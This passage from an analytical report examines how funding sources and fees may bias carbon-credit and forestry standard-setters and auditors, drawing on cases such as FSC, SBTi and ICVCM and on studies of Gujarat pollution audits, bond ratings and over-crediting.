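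That goes a little far, since they don't show that Ford made its later grant conditional on the letter's demands. It is also hard to tell how much difference the letter made. The consultants had proposed fast growth a month earlier, and reported that staff, board members, auditors and retailers such as the British chain B&Q already favoured it. At FSC's first general assembly in 1996, a B&Q representative had warned that pressing companies to ease off would be telling them to "shop elsewhere". The donors were asking for growth that FSC's staff and the main buyers of its wood already wanted, so they may have had more effect on the composition of the board than on the decision to grow.

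In 1998 the campaign group FERN pointed out to the board that nobody had checked whether there were enough well-managed forests to meet the demand. FERN also objected to how FSC had chosen the 14 countries that the plan named for special attention. FSC had considered their timber production and consumption, the conservation risks and opportunities, and its existing presence there, but not whether local people could safely object to a logging company. Malaysia was on the list, and FERN's Saskia Ozinga wrote that the authorities there had taken the passports of three of the group's friends.

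FSC had an answer to such criticism. When its board endorsed the growth plan in May 1998, it said that growth must stay within FSC's mission and principles and "the reality of social, environmental and economic conditions within each country". Counsell and Loraas argue that FSC largely ignored these limits. They cite Ontario, where the secretariat consulted only government and industry before agreeing with the provincial government on a process meant to lead to the certification of all publicly owned forest. The secretariat told critics it hoped environmental groups would see the agreement as a significant achievement. Members' protests stopped the agreement, which suggests that the membership could still overrule the secretariat when it found out in time.

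Grants also influence which work gets done. In 1999 the members voted for a working group to decide when FSC should recognise other forestry labels as equivalent to its own. The executive director reported in December 2000 that FSC had found no money for it. Meanwhile staff kept discussing recognition with the Malaysian scheme, and FSC hired a consultant to help. The secretariat also lacked the money and expertise to supervise its auditors properly, although it was devoting more resources to supervision by 2002.

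FSC's growth eventually freed it from the foundations, but left it dependent on certificate holders instead.

### The Science Based Targets initiative

The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) checks whether companies' climate targets are consistent with climate science, and has approved those of more than 8,000 companies. It has relied heavily on funding from foundations, though it also charges companies for checking their targets. At the start of 2024, its rules didn't let companies count carbon credits towards near-term cuts in their Scope 3 emissions, which come from suppliers and customers using the product. Scope 3 makes up most of many companies' emissions.

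In April 2024 SBTi's board announced that it planned to allow credits for Scope 3 emissions. According to Ostfeld, staff first assumed that someone had hacked the website, so they took the statement down. After learning it was real, they called on the chief executive and the board members behind it to resign, and complained in a public letter that the board had bypassed SBTi's own procedures. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, had estimated that looser SBTi rules could help the carbon market grow to $1 trillion by 2050.

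The announcement followed a private meeting about credits, reportedly organised by the Bezos Earth Fund, one of SBTi's largest funders. The fund's creator, Jeff Bezos, also founded Amazon, which promotes carbon credits. The fund denied having steered the decision. It was in a strong position to press for the change, but companies with large Scope 3 emissions were also asking for it, and SBTi's board had begun to include people from business.

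SBTi's leaders soon clarified that they had not changed any rule. In July 2024 the chief executive, Luiz Amaral, announced that he would leave for personal reasons. That month SBTi also published an evidence review, which found that many kinds of credit fail to deliver the promised emissions savings. Its draft standard of March 2025 still didn't let companies use credits in place of Scope 3 cuts. illuminem's *Jeff Bezos's Earth Fund under scrutiny* reports that the UK Charity Commission was advising SBTi on how to avoid conflicts of interest.

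By then the Bezos Earth Fund's three-year, $18 million grant to SBTi had run out. The fund said the grant had ended as planned. Whatever the reason, SBTi lost one of its main sources of income shortly after disappointing the people who wanted more room for credits. Other standard-setters may well remember that when their own grants come up for renewal, even if nobody at the fund intended a warning.

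### Who pays for the Integrity Council, and who sits on it

The Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market (ICVCM) sets standards for other standard-setters, such as Verra, by deciding which carbon programmes and methodologies deserve its Core Carbon Principles label. An older version of ICVCM's *Our funders* lists seven philanthropic backers, including the Bezos Earth Fund, Bloomberg Philanthropies, the Children's Investment Fund Foundation (CIFF) and Google's charitable arm, as well as early funding from the British government. Google's arm gave $2 million, according to Keating's *Google's philanthropy arm donates $2m to Integrity Council*.

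None of these foundations makes its money by selling carbon credits, but several want the market to grow. Andrew Steer, then head of the Bezos Earth Fund, said in a statement published by GFANZ, an alliance of financial companies, that carbon markets needed high integrity but that "we also need speed and scale." At least four of the seven funders signed CIFF's *Carbon Finance Philanthropic Donor Statement*, which encourages companies to engage in high-integrity markets now, on the expectation that those markets will improve over time. A donor with those views may be unhappy with a council that rejects almost everything.

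ICVCM's rules give funders no power, rights or privileges, but market participants hold three of up to 22 seats on its governing board without having to pay for them. Carbon Market Watch's *Oil spill* (2026) traces this arrangement to a taskforce that Mark Carney, then a UN climate envoy, started in 2020 to expand carbon markets. Most of the taskforce's 55 members came from companies, including BP, Shell and TotalEnergies. Jeff Swartz of BP sat on ICVCM's governing bodies from October 2021 until July 2025. The market seats have also gone to David Antonioli, Verra's former chief executive, and to Mary Grady, who represents both ACR and Architecture for REDD+ Transactions (ART), a forest-credit programme.

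People in these seats serve as individuals and may not vote on whether a programme or methodology gets the label, but they can take part in decisions on strategy and talk to the colleagues who do vote. Carbon Market Watch wants them off the board. It also found that the voting restriction appears in ICVCM's call for applicants but not clearly in its conflict-of-interest policy. Under the usual definition of a financial interest, most market participants would have a conflict from the day they joined.

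A grant-funded body can therefore give industry a say without taking its money. ICVCM has defended this as a "big tent" that brings in varied expertise. Its working group on forest methodologies included Amazon, Verra, ART, several environmental nonprofits and Wildlife Works, which had helped write the methodology behind the Kariba project.

### The forest decision

On 15 November 2024, ICVCM approved three methodologies for crediting reductions in deforestation, two from Verra and one from ART. In December, two of its expert advisers, Lambert Schneider and Juerg Fuessler, announced that they had left in protest. Schneider had left in September, before the vote, because he was concerned about where the process was heading.

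They and two colleagues set out their objections in Oeko-Institut's *The ICVCM approval of three REDD methodologies presents risks to the integrity*. All three methodologies assume that deforestation in a country or region will continue at its average rate over the past five or ten years. To test this assumption, the experts compared deforestation in 54 tropical countries in 2017–2022 with the average for 2007–2016. Deforestation had fallen to 23% of the earlier level in Uganda and risen to 213% in Cameroon.

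Suppose each country had a baseline of 10,000 hectares of deforestation a year. Uganda would have lost 2,300 hectares and could have claimed credit for saving 7,700 without doing anything. Cameroon would have lost 21,300 and would have needed to cut its deforestation by more than half to earn any credits. Such errors are unlikely to cancel out over many countries, because a government that expects to be in Uganda's position has a strong reason to join, while one in Cameroon's position will probably stay away. The credits on sale will therefore come disproportionately from places where the baseline is too high.

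ICVCM's own criteria require that a methodology be very unlikely to overestimate savings significantly. The experts concluded that none of the three met this test. Updating the baseline every five or six years should reduce the error, but under ART's rules a government can leave after one period without penalty. The experts also doubted that the insurance buffers were big enough. Three of the four governments that had submitted monitoring reports to ART were setting aside only 5% of their credits. In an earlier World Bank programme in the Zambézia region of Mozambique, two bad years had wiped out all the recorded savings.

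ICVCM told Climate Home News that four of the 26 members of its advisory groups had disagreed, and called disagreement a strength of its process. It said that some of the risks were unlikely to matter because of global deforestation trends, that the methodologies dealt with others, and that it would monitor the results. The point about trends is somewhat convincing if deforestation is not about to fall, since baselines would then be about right on average. But the worry about which governments will join remains, because that depends on differences between countries.

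Fuessler (2024), of the Swiss consultancy INFRAS, used ICVCM's own motto to criticize the decision, writing that integrity has to come before scale "and not vice versa". Schneider told Climate Home News that ICVCM had set a fairly ambitious standard that few credits could meet, and suggested several grades of label instead of one. With a single label, ICVCM had to choose between a strict standard and a large supply. Several grades would have let it endorse many forest credits as better than the old ones without calling them the best.

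Funding may have made a larger supply of credits look more attractive, given what the funders had said about scale, but there is no sign that any of them asked for the approval. Carbon Market Watch concedes that it found limited evidence of large polluters directly shaping ICVCM's rules. Some of its material points the other way. In 2021 the International Emissions Trading Association, whose members include BP, Chevron and Shell, objected to a requirement that projects prove they need carbon revenue to go ahead. It wanted to minimise any test beyond whether the law already required the project. ICVCM later refused its label to existing renewable-energy methodologies because they didn't adequately show that projects depended on credits.

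Verra didn't get everything it wanted either. According to Ostfeld, it resisted ICVCM's plan to review individual methodologies, reportedly because it feared many of its credits would fail. Eco-Business' *ICVCM approves another carbon credit standard, mangrove restoration rules as high integrity* reports that ICVCM has found 25 methodologies below its standard since 2024. ART had to change two further parts of its forest programme before ICVCM would reconsider them. By July 2026 ICVCM's label covered at least 13% of newly issued credits, according to Carbon Pulse's *CCP label now applies to at least 13% of fresh carbon credit* (2026), and ICVCM would have labelled many more if volume had been its main aim.

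ICVCM can afford these rejections as long as the grants last. By May 2026, ICVCM's *Our funders* listed three of the original seven (the Bezos Earth Fund, Google's charitable arm and the Grantham Foundation) as previous funders, and showed no current grants for individual projects. If the other foundations also stopped funding it, the simplest replacement would be a charge on labelled credits. A charge of one cent per credit would have raised about $1.1 million from the roughly 107 million credits approved so far, but it would also have given ICVCM a financial reason to approve more.

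## Evidence on whether the payer changes an auditor's or rater's verdict

A financial incentive to approve more credits matters only if people act on it. Economists have tested whether people do, mostly by studying auditors and credit raters, who judge one client at a time. Their verdicts can be checked against a second measurement or against the verdict of someone paid by a different party. The most informative test took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired the people who measured their pollution.

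### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with a high potential for pollution to send its Pollution Control Board a yearly audit. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, who is supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in the factory's waste water and chimney gases. The board could strike off an auditor for a false report, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were presumably inventing readings.

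Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the board to try a different system, described in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. Most of the plants were textile factories.

The new system changed several things at once. The researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor, whom the plant had to accept, and paid the auditor from a common fund at a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) whatever the readings were. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings were closest to the engineers' received 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000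 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Late in the second year, the engineers also visited a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had reported 93% of those plants as within the legal limit for particulates, the dust and soot from boilers, but the engineers found 59% of them above it. Most of the auditors' figures were just under the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low as to look suspicious.

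| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' particulate readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors wrongly put within the limit (net) | 29% | 5% |
| Average gap between auditors' and engineers' readings, in standard deviations | −0.30 | −0.09 |

The new system therefore eliminated about 80% of the false reports of compliance. The last row is in standard deviations, which measure how widely readings vary. For organic pollution in waste water that gets no further treatment, 0.30 standard deviations is about 60 milligrams a litre, or twice the legal limit. When Duflo and colleagues describe readings under the new system as 50% to 70% higher, they mean that auditors reported 50% to 70% of this gap, the pollution they had been leaving out, rather than that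 much more pollution overall.

Many audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, including 15 of the 34 in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when the researchers assigned it to the plant than when the plant hired it. So the improvement can't have come just from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The new system also led plants to pollute less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. A few extremely dirty plants explain part of the difference, and limiting their influence reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the plants with the highest readings. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This makes sense given how the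 board punishes violations. Among cases where it took action, it threatened to close the plant or cut off its utilities in over 70% of those with readings more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of those with readings less than one and a half times the limit.

### How much of this was the money?

The experiment can't isolate the effect of the payer, because every plant under the new system got all of the changes at once. Auditors who switched to that system were paid by a different party, but they also received a higher fee, had clients who couldn't dismiss them, and had engineers checking their work. The sample was too small to test each change separately.

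Reported pollution under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonuses began, after declining through the first year. This suggests that the bonuses contributed to the higher readings, although the researchers introduced them everywhere at once and had to assume that nothing else changed at that moment. But the new system was already producing higher readings than the old one in the first year, before anyone had promised a bonus.

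Late in the experiment, audit firms working for plants that still hired their own auditors became more accurate if the engineers had recently rechecked one of their clients. This is tentative evidence that checking can make auditors more honest even when the client pays, and it supports Verra's plan to score its auditors' performance. Duflo and colleagues doubt that checks alone would achieve much, since a plant could still look for the most lenient auditor available. For the same reason, they doubt that a common fund would work without random assignment. They also doubt that higher pay would work without checks, because auditors could keep the extra money.

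A carbon registry that adopted only the common fund therefore couldn't expect an 80% fall in false reports. But the full package doesn't look especially expensive. The researchers roughly estimate that it cost about $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits from lower pollution. They measured the effects over only two years, and the engineers might have started colluding with the auditors if the system had lasted longer.

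### When bond issuers began to pay

A change in who paid credit rating agencies in the 1970s comes closer to isolating the payer's effect. These agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and a higher rating usually lets the borrower pay less interest. Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, while its rival Standard and Poor's (S&P) kept charging investors until July 1974. For about four years, the two agencies rated the same bonds but were paid by different groups.

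Jiang, Stanford and Xie's *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (2012) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose to match Moody's. Safer bonds don't explain the rise, because they should have raised Moody's ratings too.

The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, equivalent to moving one bond in five up a full category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this lowered the interest rate by about a tenth of a percentage point, saving an issuer $51,000 a year in 1974. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds likely to bring in higher fees, or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. A general change in how S&P judged risk would probably have affected the other bonds too.

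Samuel Bonsall studied the same change and reached a more favourable conclusion in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014). An agency under contract to a company may learn things about it that investors don't know, which could explain some of the higher ratings. Bonsall found that more optimistic ratings from issuer-paid agencies predicted higher profits later, and that these agencies' default predictions improved relative to those of investor-paid agencies after they started charging issuers.

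Both explanations could be partly right, since an agency can learn more about its clients and also give the most valuable ones the benefit of the doubt. Better information doesn't obviously explain why S&P rated bonds with larger fees more generously, unless those issuers also had more good news to share. But Bonsall's results mean that a higher rating isn't necessarily inflated. The same caution applies to carbon auditors, since a developer who pays an auditor may also give it better access to the project. Better information can't explain the auditors' favourable figures in Gujarat, because the engineers' readings showed that those figures were also less accurate.

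Later studies cited by Duflo and colleagues also found signs of bias. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid one. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Griffin and Tang (2011) studied one agency's ratings of complex debt securities. The team that monitored existing ratings made more accurate judgements than the team that dealt with new business, even though the same clients paid for both. This finding gives some support for separating the people who make decisions from those who bring in revenue, as Gold Standard tries to do with its technical committees.

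### When the other side pays

Issuers who pay for ratings may bias them upwards, but investors who pay can bias ratings too. A fund that already owns a bond would lose money if a rater downgraded it, while a fund that hopes to buy the bond would benefit from a lower price. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarises research in which ratings leaned towards the paying investor's position. The bias was weaker when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who were presumably more likely to notice a distorted rating.

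Some of Isometric's buyers would rather not hear that a delivery has fallen short, much as investors who already own a bond may not want it downgraded. Cynthia Giles, a critic of carbon auditing, told Drilled that Isometric's approach matters less as a solution than as an admission by insiders that the conflict of interest is real.

Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that agencies have inflated ratings to win business, but argues that removing that incentive wouldn't by itself make ratings more accurate. A rater that earns the same whatever it concludes may be tempted to skimp on the work, which is also a risk with Isometric's flat fee. A similar concern seems to have shaped the Gujarat experiment, since it added bonuses for accuracy to a fee that already didn't depend on the result.

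Companies that buy from factories around the world often require these suppliers to follow a code of conduct, and they send auditors to check. Either the buyer or the supplier may pay for the audit, which allows a direct comparison. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied nearly 17,000 audits at almost 6,000 suppliers. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid, as critics of client-paid auditing would predict.

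But nobody assigned the payers at random. A buyer may be more willing to pay for an audit at a factory it already suspects, and the auditor would then find more violations without being any stricter. Short and colleagues found that auditors also reported fewer violations when someone on the team had visited the factory before, when the team was less experienced or less trained, and when all its members were men. A supplier could therefore make an easy audit more likely by asking for the same people again, whoever paid them.

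### Verra's auditors and 95 bad projects

The best-known study of carbon auditors, by Giles and Coglianese, examined 95 projects registered with Verra that Verra itself or peer-reviewed research had found to be seriously over-credited. The projects protected forests, distributed cookstoves or changed how farmers grew rice. In a *Science* editorial based on the study, *Auditors can't save carbon offsets* (2025), they argued that auditors whom developers select and pay cannot guarantee that credits are sound. However, the study did not compare these auditors with auditors paid by anyone else.

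These projects had undergone 305 audits, about three each. Verra had 33 approved auditors still active in December 2024, according to Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025), and 21 of them (64%) had worked on at least one of those audits. The 64% is a share of all the active auditors on Verra's list, although Mongabay described it as the share of auditors on these projects who had missed the flaws.

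Giles and Coglianese checked whether a few bad firms were responsible. They found that the 305 audits were spread across too many auditors for Verra to have solved the problem by dropping one or two. Coglianese told the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy that the 95 projects weren't representative of the market and that the study didn't measure how common over-crediting was.

We also can't tell from the count whether developers' money caused the failures. The researchers chose only projects that had passed their audits and turned out badly, so the count leaves out cases where an auditor prevented over-crediting by talking a developer out of an inflated claim. And since developers pay the auditors at all the major registries, the study had no similar projects with independently paid auditors for comparison.

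Being on the list of 21 is also weak evidence that a particular auditor was careless. Verra had 2,485 registered projects. If these had been distributed among auditors at random, an auditor with 26 projects would have had about a 64% chance of getting at least one of the 95, however careful it was. An auditor with 100 projects would almost certainly have got one. To separate careless firms from busy ones, we would need to know how many projects each firm had audited and how many it had rejected.

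Verra made a similar point in its reply but drew a more favorable conclusion. It said that four auditors were responsible for most of the validations with identified problems, and that the 95 projects were less than 4% of the total. Both statements are consistent with the figure of 21, but without knowing each firm's workload, we can't tell whether those four were unusually lenient or just validated more projects. Nobody has examined the other 2,390 projects as closely, so the 4% isn't a failure rate.

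Verra also blamed much of the over-crediting on other causes, such as the alleged fraud at C-Quest and Verra's own old forest methodologies. Coglianese and Giles answered, in the reply that REDD-Monitor reproduced, that the cause didn't matter to their argument, because audits are supposed to catch developers' fraud, mistakes and bad assumptions, and many different auditors had approved the credits anyway.

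Changing who pays the auditor would help more with some projects than with others. If C-Quest altered its data, an independent auditor with time to visit households might have noticed. Giles points out that four auditors approved the Kariba forest project and that all four are still working. But if South Pole is right that it applied Verra's methodology correctly, an auditor paid by someone else could have approved the same credits in good faith.

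The auditors' trade body, the International Association of Validation and Verification Bodies, relied on this distinction, saying that auditors check whether a project follows the rules and that the soundness of the credits "remains the responsibility of the program operator", meaning the registry. It also accused Giles and Coglianese of misleading readers by choosing only bad projects. They replied that they had disclosed that the sample wasn't representative, and that registries and developers had spent years telling buyers that auditors guaranteed the credits. The association has a good case about its members' formal duties, but an auditor's approval is worth much less to a buyer if it doesn't cover the soundness of the credits.

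Giles and Coglianese cite laboratory research on self-serving bias, the tendency to interpret evidence in favour of one's own side, and don't accuse auditors of deliberate dishonesty. In one experiment, auditors told to imagine representing the seller in an invented deal leaned towards the seller's view, though no money depended on it. When other researchers made auditors explain their reasoning to a panel, the bias got worse. If thinking of someone as a client is enough to bias an auditor, changing who pays may leave some bias in place unless auditors also stop thinking of the developer as their client. Random assignment might help with that. The Gujarat results are encouraging because the same audit firms reported much more honestly as soon as their situation changed.

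A working group of auditors, accreditors, developers and outside experts met between September 2025 and February 2026 to discuss how to supervise auditors. According to ICVCM's *Continuous Improvement Work Program report* (2026), the group recommended that carbon programmes adopt clearer rules on auditors' fees and on repeat work for the same client. New ways of paying auditors appear in the report only as an idea that some participants raised. The factory study supports a limit on repeat work, since auditors who had been to a factory before reported fewer violations. But Gujarat already had a three-year limit on repeat work when its auditors were reporting 93% of plants as within the particulate limit.

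### Forest auditors

The evidence from forestry is mainly individual cases and testimony, such as Simon Counsell's and Walter Smith's accounts of commercial and legal pressure on auditors. In 2023 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) reported in *Deforestation Inc.* that communities, environmental groups or governments had accused more than 340 certified forest-products companies of environmental crimes or other wrongdoing since 1998. About 50 of these companies held a sustainability certificate when authorities fined or convicted them.

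These cases show that auditors certified some companies that broke the law, but not how often this happened, because tens of thousands of companies hold forest certificates and the count covers a quarter of a century. A chain of custody auditor who checks a paper mill's records might also not learn about an offence in a forest the mill's owner runs elsewhere. As with carbon credits, the companies nearly always paid the auditors, so we can't tell from ICIJ's count whether independently paid auditors would have done better.

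### From single verdicts to rules

The Gujarat and bond-rating studies make it likely that assessors are more lenient when the party they assess chooses and pays them. It is less clear that the same applies to standard-setters. A Gujarati plant could replace its auditor after one bad report. Verra and FSC depend much less on any one company, so they face less of the pressure that led auditors to understate pollution. However, a lenient rule can bring a standard-setter far more money than a lenient audit brings an auditor.

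Rating agencies are a closer comparison, because they also decide how to rate whole classes of debt. A study of ratings across such classes, summarised by the journal Review of Finance, found that agencies were most optimistic about whichever class earned them the most. In 2005 they earned two and a half times as much from structured finance (securities built from pools of loans) as from corporate bonds. By 2009 they earned more from corporate bonds, and their optimism had shifted accordingly. A standard-setter that earned most of its levies from forest projects might be similarly generous to forests. But a small number of banks arranged many of the structured securities, so the agencies may have been trying to please individual clients rather than favouring a whole class.

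Verra's staff do judge individual claims when they review audits, which makes them more like the Gujarati auditors. But they have less reason to be lenient, since Verra's levy now stays almost the same if they reduce a claim. Developers also can't choose their reviewer. FSC leaves decisions on individual companies to its auditors, so the studies apply more to the auditors than to FSC itself.

Self-interest and unconscious bias could affect carbon credit audits more than pollution readings, because the audits are harder to check. An engineer can measure the dust from a chimney a second time, but a second auditor of a forest project can only offer another opinion.

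Even where a second measurement was possible, the Gujarat system could only make auditors apply the existing rules honestly, because it changed who paid for the readings but left the legal limits the same. Similarly, an independent carbon auditor would still approve every credit that a generous methodology allowed.

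## Evidence on whether revenue changes the standards themselves

If auditors can honestly approve whatever a generous methodology allows, we need to know why standard-setters adopt generous methodologies and keep them. Critics say they do so because higher volume brings in more revenue. Nobody has tested this with an experiment like the one in Gujarat, so the evidence is all observational. Researchers have measured how lax some rules were, and we can compare standard-setters with different funding sources. But these bodies also differ in what they certify, who their buyers are and when they wrote their rules.

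A clean test would randomly assign half of a group of standard-setters covering the same kind of project to a levy and the rest to a fixed income, then measure over several years how far their credits exceeded the real savings. The next best test would compare a standard-setter that changed its source of income with a rival that didn't, as happened when S&P began charging bond issuers. Verra's recent move from charging for approved tonnes to charging for claimed tonnes comes fairly close. Researchers could check whether its reviewers now cut more from claims, but that would test Verra's decisions on individual claims, not its rules.

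### How much over-crediting there was

*Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects. Each study compared projects with a credible alternative, such as similar forests outside the project or the same factory before it could earn credits. The projects had received 972 million credits, about a fifth of all credits issued by the main international and private programmes. Probst and colleagues estimate that about 16% of the projects' credits represented real reductions and the other 812 million did not.

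| Project type | Programmes studied | Share of credits that were real |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying HFC-23, an industrial waste gas | UN programmes | 68% |
| Avoided deforestation | Verra | 25% |
| Destroying SF₆, another waste gas | UN programme, in Russia | 16% |
| Efficient cookstoves | Mostly private programmes | 11% |
| Wind power in China | UN programme | 0% |
| Improved forest management in the United States | California | 0% |

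The zeros mean researchers found no statistically significant reduction, so a small real effect is possible. The forest figure is also uncertain, because two research teams evaluated the same 26 projects and put the real share at 10.5% and 18.5%.

A later review, *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026), combined six evaluations of 44 forest projects. In 36 of the 44, deforestation was lower than in comparable forests. But the developers had claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation in total as the independent estimates supported (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 26.5). The average ratio for a single project was lower, at 4.1, which suggests that some of the largest claims were among the most exaggerated. Two projects in Madagascar and one in Peru achieved more than they had claimed.

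Some people in the industry reject such findings because the researchers use global satellite maps, which they say miss clearings that developers' own maps pick up. Swinfield and colleagues checked this inside 36 project areas. A European Union map showed more clearing than the developers' maps, with a median deforestation rate of 0.26% a year compared with 0.17%. They couldn't repeat the check in the developers' comparison areas, because the project documents don't report deforestation rates there, so the objection might still hold for those areas. But there is a simpler explanation for the high baselines. In the 17 projects that had published maps, the comparison areas were easier to reach than the project forests and had already lost more trees. One Peruvian project's comparison area was about 14 hours' travel away on average, while its own forest was over 25 hours away. People tend to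 clear accessible forest first, so a forecast based on such an area will probably be too high.

Barbara Haya of the University of California, Berkeley, and colleagues examined the four Verra methodologies behind almost all forest-protection credits. In *Quality Assessment of REDD+ Carbon Crediting* (2023), they concluded that such projects are "ill-suited" to producing offsets. Carbon Market Watch, a campaign group that opposes offsetting, paid for the research. The group's summary, *Exposing the methodological failures of REDD+ forestry projects* (2023), lists errors besides inflated baselines. Developers' estimates of the carbon in their forests were 23% to 30% higher than the researchers' own. The methodologies prescribed leakage deductions of 10% to 70% but gave developers ways to reduce them, and the projects studied deducted only 4.4% on average.

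These errors multiply. Suppose a project prevents 100,000 tonnes of emissions within its borders but pushes 20% of them elsewhere, so it should receive 80,000 credits. If the developer overestimates the forest's carbon by 25% and deducts only 4.4% for leakage, the project receives 119,500 credits, about 50% more than it should, even with a perfect baseline.

In its reply to the Berkeley team, Verra agreed with much of the criticism and said that most of the recommendations matched changes it had been working on for two years. It defended ignoring leakage into other countries by saying that every other standard ignores it too and that a project in Zambia cannot enforce measures in Zimbabwe. But a developer's inability to prevent such leakage doesn't explain why it should receive credits for emissions that have only moved across a border. Verra did promise to review the policy.

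Haya told the news site Common Dreams that the core causes of over-crediting were "a combination of incentives and uncertainty". We can judge how much each contributes by looking first at a programme whose rule-writer collects no levy, and then at projects that paid the same levy but differed in how easy they were to check.

### California's forests

California limits emissions from large polluters and lets them meet part of their obligations with offset credits, most of which come from forests. A state agency, the California Air Resources Board, writes the rules and issues the credits, but earns nothing per credit. If per-credit levies were the main cause of lax rules, California's rules should have been much stricter than Verra's.

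In *Systematic over-crediting in California's forest carbon offsets program*, Badgley, Freeman and colleagues (2022) found that the programme gave landowners too many credits. A landowner gets most of the credits at the start, based on the difference between the carbon now in the forest and the average amount it would hold over the next 100 years if the owner logged it without the programme. The owner proposes that second figure, but it can't be lower than the regional average for similar forests. In 89% of the projects, it was within 5% of the regional average, so the agency's averages largely determined how many credits landowners received.

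Those averages combined very different forests. In one region that runs inland from the Pacific coast, conifer forests held an average of 121.8 tonnes of carbon dioxide per acre, but those in the wetter western part held 150.5. An owner with 10,000 acres of ordinary western forest could therefore claim the 28.7-tonne difference on each acre, or 287,000 credits before deductions, without changing anything. Projects clustered in that western part.

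Badgley and colleagues recalculated the credits of 65 projects by comparing each with forests of similar species. They found that 30.0 million of the 102.1 million credits (29%) were excess, worth about $410 million at the time. The worst case was in New Mexico, where the rules let a project be classed under a forest type whose official average was zero. It received 4.4 million credits, none of which were justified under the recalculated average. A few projects received too few credits. The Environmental Defense Fund's *New Research Shows Opportunity to Improve California Forest Carbon Market* also reports overestimates in one ecologically diverse region.

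The 29% covers only this one error, so it can't be compared with the figures for Verra's forests. Probst and colleagues used a broader measure and found no detectable reductions for California, against 25% for Verra. But the projects differ, since California's owners mostly promise to log less, while Verra's developers promise to keep other people from clearing the forest.

California is an imperfect comparison because the agency copied its design from a fee-funded registry. The Climate Action Reserve, a nonprofit that charges for each credit it issues and so has an incentive to issue more, made the original mistake when it drew up the regions and averages for the voluntary market. The agency, which has no such incentive, used the same numbers in its 2011 and 2014 rules. It updated them with the US Forest Service in 2015 but kept the method, so the mistake stayed in place for years.

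Private registries also earn fees within the state programme. The California Air Resources Board's *Offset Project Registries* explains that approved registries help with project listing, reporting and verification. ACR (2026) charges 30 cents to activate each credit and three cents to cancel it when the state replaces it with a state-issued credit, so a project with 100,000 credits pays $33,000. Climate Action Reserve (2025) charges 19 cents for each credit issued. At these rates, the 30 million excess credits would have earned the registries between $5.7 million and $9.9 million. ACR also charges developers eight cents a tonne if they list a California project with it and move to another registry before receiving credits, which makes shopping around more expensive.

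These fees could make a registry less careful when it checks a project, but they don't explain California's over-crediting very well, because the main error was in the state's averages. Projects could follow the rules exactly and still receive too many credits. The agency may have wanted a large supply of credits even without collecting a levy, since plentiful offsets make it cheaper for companies to comply with an emissions cap. Badgley and colleagues observe that the programme erred on the side of making more forests eligible.

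### Different projects, same levy

The Clean Development Mechanism, a UN programme set up under the Kyoto Protocol, let rich countries meet part of their climate targets by paying for projects in poorer ones. It also charged by the credit, so it can't show how a standard-setter behaves without a levy. In 2005 the protocol's member governments set the administrative levy at 10 US cents for each of a project's first 15,000 credits in a year and 20 cents for each one after that. A project with 100,000 credits in a year paid $18,500, not much less than the $23,000 Verra now charges. We can still use the programme to compare projects that paid the same levy.

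The levy was the same for HFC-23 and wind projects, but about two thirds of the HFC-23 credits were real and apparently none of the wind credits were. Destroying HFC-23 costs money and brings in none, so a factory has little reason to do it unless someone pays or a law requires it. A wind farm sells electricity, and carbon credits add only a little to its income. One study compared 1,494 Chinese wind farms in the UN programme with others built without its support, and found no significant evidence that the supported farms had needed the help.

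Even with HFC-23, factories could exploit the fact that a meter measures how much gas a factory destroys, but not how much it would have produced without the credits. Two factories in the UN programme produced less waste gas during periods when they couldn't earn credits for it. Factories in Russia, under a sister programme, abruptly produced more as soon as they could earn more credits by doing so. Despite its levy, the board of the Clean Development Mechanism tightened its rules in response, but most factories never used the new version because demand for their credits had disappeared.

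Cookstoves allow a similar comparison within the private market. Probst and colleagues report that the main methodology with the lowest risk of over-crediting is a Gold Standard one that requires developers to measure stove or fuel use directly. Gold Standard's other methodologies, for which it also charges a levy, rely partly on surveys, and respondents may give the answers they think the developer wants.

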